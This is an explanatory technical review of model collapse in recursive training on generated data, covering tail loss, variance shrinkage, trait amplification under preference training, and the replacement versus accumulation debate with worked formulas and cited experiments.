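# Recursive training on generated data: model collapse, tail loss and exaggerated content

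## How model outputs return to training

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video resembling the examples they were trained on. Those examples once came almost entirely from people, but a growing share now comes from earlier models. Names for this practice include recursive training, iterative retraining and the self-consuming loop. Its best-known hazard is model collapse, in which successive models drift further from the distribution of human-made content, usually starting with its rare parts. Researchers disagree on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions.

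Generated data is content that a model produced, which many papers call synthetic data. Human data is content that people made without a model, often called real data. A round is one cycle in which a model generates data and the next model trains on it.

### Fitting, sampling and the tail

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

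$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A language model writes by drawing a token from its probability distribution for the next position, appending it and drawing again. Training fits that distribution to existing text by adjusting the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. An image generator likewise represents a distribution over images. In recursive training, developers fit a distribution to samples, draw new samples from it, fit the next distribution to those samples, and so on.

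Schaeffer and colleagues informally define the tail of a distribution as the real data with low probability. In text, this could be a minority dialect or an obscure fact. Suppose one document in 10,000 is in a particular dialect. A sample of 10,000 documents contains one such document on average, but about 37% of samples contain none. A model fitted to one of those samples has no examples of the dialect to learn from. Common material appears thousands of times in the same sample and comes through almost unchanged.

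The usual measure of how well a language model fits a text is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Many papers instead report its logarithm, the cross-entropy.

Perplexity is an average, so a model can lose the dialect above with hardly any change in the figure. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish population risk (the expected loss over all human data) from tail risk (the expected loss on the tail alone). Repetitive text also gets a low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict from the one before. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* when they trained models on the models'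 own outputs. They added a version of perplexity calculated by predicting each token from only a short block of preceding text, so that repetition could no longer lower the score.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, from the web, books, code and documents, and says that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much as they use. The model is trained to predict the next token, and the resulting base model continues text. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied the name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

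Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to produce those responses, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also calls this stage instruction fine-tuning. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, hired labelers wrote the responses.

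Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people for comparisons, which are easier to give than demonstrations. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the pipeline, the SFT model writes pairs of answers and people mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r$. The common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the gap in score:

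$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm next adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for straying from the SFT model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, times a weight $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only near the text on which it trained, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best attainable model under this objective has a simple form,

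$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model. In other words, training reweights what the model already produced, and a small $\beta$ reweights it harshly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for $r$, put the result into the Bradley–Terry model and obtained a loss on the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$:

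$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps where the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

### Four routes back

Generated data can enter at any of these stages. The web crawl was the first route to worry people. Users post model outputs, crawlers collect them, and the next pretraining set includes them, generally without a label. Measurements of their share are disputed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out that LAION-5B, a large crawled collection of images, already contains generated ones. They add that people selected much of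 the web's generated content before it was posted, so a crawl does not collect a random sample of what models produce.

Developers also generate training text on purpose. TinyStories is a set of short stories at a kindergarten reading level, 470 million tokens long, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) used it as the "real" starting data for their language experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the original corpus in that study was itself generated by models. Developers can now use dedicated software to generate data, such as the framework for text and other media in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). Unlike with a web crawl, the developer knows which text is generated, chooses the prompts and can discard the failures.

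A third source is the reuse of model answers in fine-tuning. When a weaker model trains on a stronger one's answers, people in the field loosely call this distillation. Lambert judges in *Lecture 7* that generated answers have "largely won" over human ones for instruction data. The datasets have grown quickly, from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Stanford Alpaca (2023) to 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3 (2025). A model may also train on its own answers. In rejection sampling, developers draw many answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model and fine-tune on the best. Lambert lists Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1 among the models whose training included such a stage.

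Model outputs can also return to training through preference data, which record which of several outputs a person or model preferred. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how products collect these records from users, such as by showing two ChatGPT answers side by side, putting thumbs up and down buttons under a reply, or offering several Midjourney images for one prompt. Companies vary in whether they train on these choices or use them only for evaluation. When they do train on them, returning model outputs to training is part of the method, because preference data work best if the candidates come from the current model or a closely related one. The chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, so the choice cannot count against a mannerism that all of them share.

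Both people and models judge outputs. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs $1 to $10 or more when a person makes it and less than a cent when a model does. Lambert also cites research in which models favored their own generations.

People's choices among generated outputs also return to training indirectly, by affecting what gets published. Choosing some outputs over others before anyone publishes them or trains on them is called curation. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Midjourney, which offers a user four images. Only the one the user requests in higher resolution enters the JourneyDB dataset. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) also count rating, editing and reposting as curation.

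### Three changes under one name

Discussions of model collapse tend to conflate three changes in content: loss of rare content, loss of variety, and a shift in the typical output toward an extreme. A model that writes restaurant reviews could show any of them. It may stop reviewing a cuisine that accounted for one in several thousand reviews, while the rest stay as varied as before. It may give every review the same four-paragraph structure while still covering every cuisine. Or its average review may become more enthusiastic, whether or not the range of cuisines and structures changes.

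Schaeffer and colleagues list the disappearance of tail data and the collapse of variance as separate definitions of model collapse, and note that tail loss can be much subtler. None of their eight definitions covers typical output moving in a particular direction, so a study that tests for collapse may not measure anything that would detect caricature.

In the mathematical model of Ferbach and colleagues, where each round trains only on curated outputs, the expected reward climbs to its maximum while the variance of the reward falls to zero. Very different outputs can still remain if they score equally well. In experiments, the connection between a growing trait and falling diversity is looser. Roe and colleagues gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism and then trained them in repeated rounds of DPO. They tracked the branching factor, which measures how widely a model spreads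 its probability over possible continuations. The branching factor rose at first as the trait grew, and fell in the runs where the text lost coherence.

### Exaggeration and amplification

A model exaggerates a trait when it expresses the trait more strongly than the people or texts it imitates do. If the trait grows from one round to the next, that is amplification. The RLHF formula shows how a single training run can produce exaggeration.

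Suppose people open one answer in five with a compliment, and an SFT model matches that rate exactly. Given two otherwise equal answers, raters pick the one with the compliment 73% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry is a reward gap of 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a compliment by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. This raises the share of answers with a compliment from 20% to 65% before any recursive training.

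Now let the developers take the new model as the starting point and reference for a second run with the same raters. The odds grow by the same factor again, and the share reaches 93%. That is amplification. If they begin the second run from the original SFT model, they get 65% once more, however often they repeat it. (Real runs do not reach the optimum exactly, so the figures are only an illustration.)

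For experiments one needs a threshold. Roe and colleagues had a model score each response for the trait from 1 to 100. They count a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score stands at least 15 points above that of the seed model, the one into which they first trained the trait:

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ge 15$$

They chose 15 points to stay clear of noise between runs. A score that holds roughly steady is maintenance, and a falling one is decay. A model can therefore grossly exaggerate human writing without showing amplification, if its predecessor exaggerated it just as much. The same is true of a verbal tic, a word or construction that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. The goblins that became conspicuous in ChatGPT's answers in spring 2026 were clearly an exaggeration, but we can tell whether they were also amplified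 only by comparing successive models.

### Replacement and accumulation

Much depends on what each round trains on. Gerstgrasser and colleagues contrast two regimes. Under replacement, a round uses only the newest generated data. Under accumulation, generated data join all earlier data, human data included. If $H$ is the human dataset and $G_t$ what model $t$ generates, the next model's training set is

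$$D_{t+1}=G_t\quad\text{(replacement)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad D_{t+1}=H\cup G_1\cup\dots\cup G_t\quad\text{(accumulation)}$$

If all batches are the same size, human data make up a tenth of the accumulated set after nine generated batches and a hundredth after ninety-nine. The human data stay in the set, but their share tends to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider accumulation the more realistic assumption, and cite the growth of Meta's training sets from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Theorists often study a third arrangement, in which every round mixes in a fixed fraction of human or other reference data. Ferbach and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both study this arrangement.

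Both model weights and generated data can pass from one training round to the next. In their SFT experiments, Roe and colleagues started each round from the same initial model, so only the generated text carried the trait forward. In their continual DPO experiments, the weights carried over too, as they do when a company keeps updating a deployed model.

### Four views of the outcome

Shumailov and colleagues, who named model collapse, argue that repeated training on generated data erases the tail first and eventually leaves a distribution that barely resembles the original. Gerstgrasser and colleagues attribute the collapse to discarding human data, and report that adding generated data to the human data instead avoids it. Ferbach and colleagues consider selection the decisive step, because users and reward models favor some outputs over others, and repeated selection pushes content toward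 whatever scores highest. Roe and colleagues find that models mostly inherit or lose their predecessors' traits, and reliably amplify them only when preference training continues on the same weights.

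## The view that repeated training erases rare content

The first view rests on sampling losses like that of the rare dialect in the previous section. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, it starts with that model's gaps and adds more. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss of the tail early model collapse. In late model collapse, the model converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with far less variance.

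### Losing rare items by chance

An item with probability $p$ is absent from $n$ independent samples with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

For $p=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$ this probability is 37%, the same as for the dialect. Assume that the model exactly reproduces every frequency in its training set. An item absent from one training set then has probability zero in the model and therefore, under replacement, in every later round.

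Items that survive the first draw can still be lost in the next one. With 1,000 samples in each training set, the chance that an item has disappeared is roughly as follows.

| Training sets drawn | Item at 1 in 1,000 | Item at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

The rarer item's average frequency over all runs never changes, so in the 16% of runs that still contain it after ten draws, it is on average about six times as common as it was at the start. Chance alone can make a trait disappear from one chain of models and become conspicuous in another.

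Shumailov and colleagues follow the process to its end. Once all the samples in a training set are identical, every later training set is identical too, and no other state is permanent. The process therefore reaches such a state with probability 1, and each item's chance of being the sole survivor equals its original probability. An item at one in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only thing the model produces. (Population geneticists use the same model for the loss of gene variants in small populations, which they call genetic drift.)

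That end state takes many rounds to reach, however. The chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ falls on average by a factor of $1-1/n$ per round, so with 1,000 samples it takes about 690 rounds to halve. Most of the rarest items are gone within ten rounds. Early collapse is therefore hard to see, because the tail can disappear while overall variety has barely changed.

Druck and Smith (2026) give a smaller example in *RAG Collapse*, in which a fair die is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. If no 2 came up, the reweighted die can never roll a 2. At least one face is missing in about 73% of such trials.

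Unlike frequency tables, language models generalize, so they can give a reasonable probability to a sentence that never occurred in training. This helps preserve rare content that follows patterns found in common material, such as an unusual combination of ordinary words, but it cannot supply an obscure fact or a dialect's vocabulary once these no longer appear in the data. A larger sample also limits the risk to rarer items. In a sample of $n$ documents, an item is at serious risk of being lost when its probability is around $1/n$ or below, so a corpus of a billion documents is very unlikely to miss something that appears in one document per million.

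### A drifting mean and a shrinking variance

The Gaussian, or normal, distribution makes it possible to calculate how fast variety goes. It has two parameters, the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. In each round, one draws $n$ samples from the current model, computes their mean and their variance (with the usual unbiased formula), and uses those two numbers as the next model:

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt n}\,Z_t,\qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2=\sigma_t^2\,\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

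Here $Z_t$ is a standard normal variable and $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a chi-squared variable, whose average is $n-1$.

With 100 samples, the first step typically moves the mean by about a tenth of a standard deviation, in a random direction. The next round starts from this shifted mean, with no information about the original, so the errors accumulate as a random walk.

The variance estimate is unbiased, so the average variance over all possible runs stays constant, but the variance in a typical run shrinks. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor with an average of 1 and, for 100 samples, a standard deviation of about 14%. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves $1.14\times0.86\approx0.98$ of the original, so a typical run loses about 1% of its variance per round. At that rate, the variance halves about every 69 rounds,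 and about a thousandth of it is left after 690.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. They treat the total variance as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. A martingale that cannot go below zero must converge. But each round multiplies the variance by a factor that keeps differing noticeably from 1, so the limit cannot be positive. Shumailov and colleagues prove the same for original data of any shape, provided that every later round fits a Gaussian. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) adds bounds on the probability that a given spread survives a given number of rounds, and checks them with 10 samples a round, where the variance halves about every six rounds.

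As the variance shrinks, the mean moves in smaller steps and eventually settles. For large $n$, it ends within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the original mean in half of all runs, regardless of the exact sample size. A typical run therefore ends as a narrow distribution, somewhat off center. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance between the model and the original data grows without limit, but this growth comes from rare runs in which the variance explodes.

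Some researchers have described collapse mainly as drift and others mainly as shrinkage. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows that the two contribute equally to the information lost. For a single round, a short calculation gives the same split. If one measures the loss by KL divergence, the expected cost of estimating both parameters is approximately

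$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\Delta\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\Delta\sigma^2)^2]}{4\sigma^4}\approx\frac{1}{2n}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

If the variance were known, the second term would be absent. Practical models have to estimate the variance, which doubles the rate of degradation. The ICML paper proves that no estimator can fundamentally improve on this rate. It calls the contraction a "silent killer" because it happens without any obvious shift in the distribution.

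Larger samples slow both processes, and samples that grow quickly enough from round to round can stop them. Ott proves that collapse occurs in the Gaussian case unless the data grow fast enough or remain in the training set. Samples must grow faster still when the error is consistent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) considers an estimate of the mean that is off in the same direction every round, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. These errors add up instead of partly cancelling as random errors do, so the sample size has to grow faster than the square of the round number. By round 100, that means more than 10,000 times the original sample.

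Sampling error is negligible for a large corpus as a whole, but it is a real threat to the small populations within it. With a billion samples, the variance would take about 690 million rounds to halve. Each small population, however, has its own effective sample size. If only 100 documents describe a certain village, the variety within those 100 could shrink at the rate for $n=100$, no matter how many other documents the corpus contains. A model that shares what it learns across topics would lose that variety more slowly.

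### Errors that larger samples do not remove

Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error, which can compound from one round to the next. The primary one, in their view, is the sampling error described so far, which they call statistical approximation error. It disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Functional expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the true distribution. If the data form two separate Gaussian humps and the model is a single Gaussian, the fit covers the empty region between the humps even with infinitely many samples. Without other errors, this happens only once, and the damage persists but does not grow, because the second model can represent the first one's output exactly.

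Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Even when a network can represent the distribution, gradient descent or the choice of training objective can lead it to learn a different one. This error can recur every round, regardless of the amount of data. The three types of error interact in ways that are hard to predict. Shumailov and colleagues stress that more capacity can help or hurt, since a more expressive model may either counteract noise in the samples or reproduce it.

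Their proofs cover only replacement, in which each new round of data comes entirely from the latest model. The general framework lets a round mix output from the latest model, data from the previous round and original data, in proportions $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but the proofs apply only when $\beta=\gamma=0$. The published article at first gave this condition as $\alpha=\gamma=0$, which would have excluded the latest model's output. Shumailov and colleagues fixed the misprint in an *Author Correction* (2025).

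### Text after nine rounds

For language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model predict the next 64 tokens after each, which produced a dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine rounds, in five runs with different random seeds. Fine-tuning on the human text lowered the model's perplexity on the original task from 115 to 34.

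In one version of the experiment, no original text remained after the first round, and each model trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. The paper gives the resulting decline in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. The second reading is more likely because the starting figure was 34. Either way, the later models were still far better than the model before fine-tuning. In the other version, every round included a random 10% of the original text and training lasted ten epochs, and performance declined only slightly. The retained text probably explains most of the difference, but the number of epochs also changed, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

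Over the rounds, the models produced more sequences to which the first model, trained on human text, assigned a high probability, and also more that the first model would almost never have produced. The paper's best-known example starts from a passage on medieval church towers. The first model continued it with muddled but relevant sentences about Revival architecture. By the fifth round the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

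The text contained so many repeated phrases that repetition might have caused the decline. Shumailov and colleagues tested this by penalizing repetition during generation. The models then produced less suitable continuations, and perplexity was double that of the original experiment.

Two features of the experiment limit the conclusions it supports. First, the models generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. This favors common phrasing from the start, so finite samples alone don't explain the narrowing. Second, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model in every round. They chose not to train larger models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions.

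A loop can narrow output even without retraining. Druck and Smith, of the firm Graphite Growth, had commercial language models answer 1,019 questions from web references, turn some of the answers into articles and then use those articles as references. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, 22% of pairs of answers were paraphrases of each other at the start and 89% at the end. When the models were asked who the best Twitch streamers are, different names survived in different runs, much as we would expect from the counting argument. But the models also cited their own articles more often than other references of similar quality, so chance was not the only cause.

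### Quality against diversity in images

Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models from scratch in three kinds of loop. In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trains only on generated images. The synthetic augmentation loop adds a fixed set of human data to the generated images, and the fresh data loop adds newly collected human data in every round. The researchers named the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* explains that the disease spread because farmers fed cows the processed remains of other cows.

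They used 70,000 photographs of faces with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, and 60,000 handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. A third measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the two sets as a whole and is lower when they match more closely.

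When each model in the fully synthetic loop drew its samples without bias, both precision and recall fell. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern, possibly a by-product of the network's architecture, which became more prominent with each round. By the tenth round the digits were illegible, and the clusters for the ten digits were merging into one. The cross-hatching shows that repeated training can amplify a small systematic error in the model as well as remove content, even when nobody selects for that error.

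Curation biases the sample, and so do settings that keep a model close to its most typical images. Alemohammad and colleagues represent these practices with a number $\lambda$, which is 1 for unbiased sampling and 0 if the model produces only its most typical output. When they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.7 for the faces and 0.5 for the digits, precision rose, but recall fell faster than before. In a run with $\lambda=0.8$, the digits stayed legible but contracted around a single set of ten, and recall was zero.

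In the Gaussian model, biased sampling multiplies the variance by $\lambda$ before every fit. With 100 samples and $\lambda=0.9$, the variance halves about every six rounds, instead of every 69 without the bias. The steps of the mean shrink along with the variance, so its random walk stops sooner and the surviving output remains close to real examples, which preserves quality. Larger samples hardly slow this loss of diversity. With a billion samples and the same $\lambda$, the variance would still halve in under seven rounds. For large systems, favoring typical output is therefore a much more serious problem than sampling error.

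Keeping the human images in the training set slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the StyleGAN2 version of the augmentation loop, the set also kept the generated images from all earlier rounds, and FID still rose. A rise over a handful of rounds could still level off later, as it must in linear regression with accumulated data, where Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error is bounded.

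Fresh human data made more difference. In that loop, the models' quality settled at a level that depended on the amounts of human and generated data and on $\lambda$, but not on the first model's quality. Alemohammad and colleagues then simulated a 100-dimensional Gaussian to find when generated data help. For each mixture, they calculated how many human samples alone would give the same accuracy. With unbiased sampling, generated data always helped because they carried information from human data that earlier models had seen. With biased sampling, generated data helped up to a threshold and did harm beyond it. The tolerable ratio of generated to human data shrank as the amount of human data grew.

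Both this study and that of Shumailov and colleagues are early results, first circulated in 2023. They used models that were small even then, and simpler arrangements of data than a commercial developer would use. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), Alemohammad's group describes a training method that fully prevented the decline in its experiments with an augmentation loop.

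### Losses that averages miss

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance falls too slowly to matter much in practice. Image quality and diversity still deteriorate within a few rounds, which they attribute to the models' shift from generating new images to copying their training data.

They trained diffusion models under replacement on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how far each generated image $x$ in a set $G$ was from the nearest training image $z$ in the set $D$:

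$$\mathrm{GS}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\min_{z\in D}\kappa(x,z)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a distance between images, and a high value of this generalization score means that the output is new. When training started from 32,768 photographs, the first models produced images with little resemblance to any in the training set, but after several rounds, later models could only copy their training images. The score fell almost exponentially, and faster for smaller datasets. With 1,024 photographs, the model copied from the first round.

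The number of training images stayed constant, so a shortage of images cannot explain the change. Shi and colleagues point to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out the data are, which they estimate from the distance between each training image and its nearest neighbor. The generated images gathered in many tight clusters, while the overall range they covered stayed about the same. A model trained on such clusters has less to learn than the number of images suggests, so it can memorize the images more easily. Across rounds and dataset sizes, entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalization score, while variance correlated with it much more weakly. Entropy and the generalization score both depend on nearest-neighbor distances, so part of their correlation may come from how they are defined. The paper does not establish whether entropy falls because of finite data,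 training error, sampling error or the model's bias.

Their remedy was to choose training images that were as far as possible from one another. When each model trained on a fixed-size subset of all human and generated images so far, this reduced the FID in round eight from 75.7 to 44.7. When they applied the method to faces, 65% of the chosen images in that round were human data, against 12.5% under random choice. The method selected more human images without using labels because the generated ones had clumped together, so much of the improvement may reflect a larger share of human data.

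Ordinary monitoring can miss the early part of such a decline. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the entropy of the models' predictions fell well before standard validation metrics showed any harm.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) tries to forecast the loss of a particular rare mode, meaning a distinct cluster of unusual examples. It separates the whole category from its core, the most characteristic examples. In one experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting only bags would have missed this loss. Noise that enters the generated data between rounds can produce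 both results, because it pushes other items across the category's loose boundary and scatters typical bags away from the core.

Running hundreds of long chains for every possible mix of data would take a great deal of computation, so Zhang and colleagues train many models for a single round each and record how the output depends on the number of rare examples in the training set. The laws of sampling give the exact probability of each count in the next training set. They combine these probabilities with their measurements to calculate the chance that after six rounds the model produces the core at less than half its proper rate. They fixed the forecasts before running the full chains to test them. For nine of ten models on two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a diffusion model whose behavior changed from round to round, the forecasts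 were off by 16.4 points.

The experiments are small, with 128 examples in each training set, and the method requires naming the rare mode and defining its core in advance. It can estimate the risk of losing bags, but it can't find modes that nobody thought to monitor, which are the ones a developer is most likely to lose from a web-sized corpus.

### Why human data gain value

People who hold this view conclude that loss is much easier to prevent than to undo. Once an item has disappeared from both the model and its training data, further rounds of generation cannot restore it except by accident, so someone has to add it back from an outside source. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, show theoretically that error grows exponentially under recursive training without sufficient human data, though they also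 propose having the model check its own output.

*A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that the long-run outcome depends on whether an external source contributes samples, "howsoever minor" the contribution. With outside samples, an item that disappears in the counting example can return, but a small supply brings rare items back only occasionally. If people wrote 100 of the 1,000 samples in each round, an item that makes up one in 1,000 human samples would return from human data about once every ten rounds. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that a gradually declining share of human data eventually fails. In its Gaussian model, a constant share always does better than a declining one with the same total amount of human data.

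Shumailov and colleagues therefore treat the origin of data as a practical concern. A developer who cannot tell human text from generated text cannot maintain the share of either in the training data. They see an advantage for companies that collected web text before language models became common, and expect records of genuine human interactions with models to become more valuable. They also consider the loss of the tail a fairness problem, because low-probability events often concern marginalized groups. They suggest that the companies building and deploying language models share information to help trace where text comes from, but admit that nobody yet knows how to track generated content at scale.

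Watermarks, hidden patterns that let software recognize generated content, are another possibility. Alemohammad and colleagues warn that a watermark is itself an artifact, and that a training loop that strengthens cross-hatching on faces might also strengthen watermarks.

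## The view that collapse comes from discarding human data

The collapse proofs of Shumailov and colleagues assume replacement, in which each round discards all earlier data. People who hold the second view blame this assumption for the alarming results, and say that developers keep their earlier data. Training sets still include books, photographs and web pages from before generative models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, compared the published training data of successive Llama, GPT and Phi models, and concluded that developers reuse old data while collecting more. For example, The Stack, a collection of code, was used to train successive Phi models. Most of this evidence comes from older models, because papers since 2023 seldom list their training data. If discarding human data causes the collapse, developers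 can avoid it by keeping the data they already have.

### Why the error stops growing

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this for linear regression, extending an analysis of replacement by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. Each example has an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and a label $y=x\cdot w^*+\varepsilon$, where $w^*$ is the true relationship and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The human dataset has $T$ examples. Because of the noise, a least-squares fit to them misses $w^*$ by a random error $\eta_1$. If the inputs are standard normal, its expected squared size is

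$$E_1=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

The fitted model then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance. A fit to these new labels alone recovers the previous model plus a new, independent error of the same expected size. Under replacement, that fit is the next model:

$$\hat w_n=\hat w_{n-1}+\eta_n\quad\Rightarrow\quad E_n=n\,E_1$$

Under accumulation, the model fits all $n$ batches together. Since every batch has the same inputs, the result is simply the average of the separate fits. The first $n-1$ of these average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the newest one is $\hat w_{n-1}+\eta_n$, so

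$$\hat w_n=\frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1}+\hat w_{n-1}+\eta_n}{n}=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{\eta_n}{n}$$

Dividing an error by $n$ divides its square by $n^2$, which gives

$$E_n=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1\approx1.64\,E_1$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, $d=100$ and $T=1{,}101$, the first model's error is 0.1. The tenth model's error is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation.

By the tenth round, accumulation also provides ten times as much training data as replacement, which might explain the difference. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a version of replacement in which model $n$ trains on $nT$ examples, all from the latest model. The error then grows as $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$, which is roughly the logarithm of $n$ and has no upper limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of $E_1$.

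| Models trained | Replacement | Replacement with growing samples | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

More data slows the growth, but only keeping the old batches stops it. Even then, the share of human data falls toward zero, but this does little harm here because the early generated batches came from models fitted closely to the human data and preserve most of its information in the training set.

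Even when the error is bounded, the first model, which trains on human data alone, is the best in the series. When $T$ is much larger than $d$, ending with 1.64 times its error is about as bad as throwing away 39% of the human data at the start. Ten batches of human labels, by contrast, would reduce the error to a tenth of $E_1$, so a developer who mistook nine generated batches for human ones would end up with about 15 times the error they expected. Ott likewise concludes that careful accumulation can prevent catastrophe but that generated data still cause problems for scaling and generalization.

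### Tests on text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters, began with a perplexity of 6.2 on held-out stories (a cross-entropy of 1.82). By the fourth round, perplexity rose to 10.9 with replacement and fell to 5.7 with accumulation. When new data replaced the old but the dataset grew each round, perplexity was 8.8, between the other two results, as in the regression. Llama 2 models with up to 126 million parameters showed the same pattern.

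Under replacement, the GPT-2 model's perplexity reached 18 by the tenth round at a sampling temperature of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model strongly favor its most likely tokens, it reached about 19,000. Under accumulation, perplexity was 5.8 in the fourth round even at the lower temperature. But the accumulation runs lasted only about five rounds, half as many as the replacement runs, presumably because the training set grows each round.

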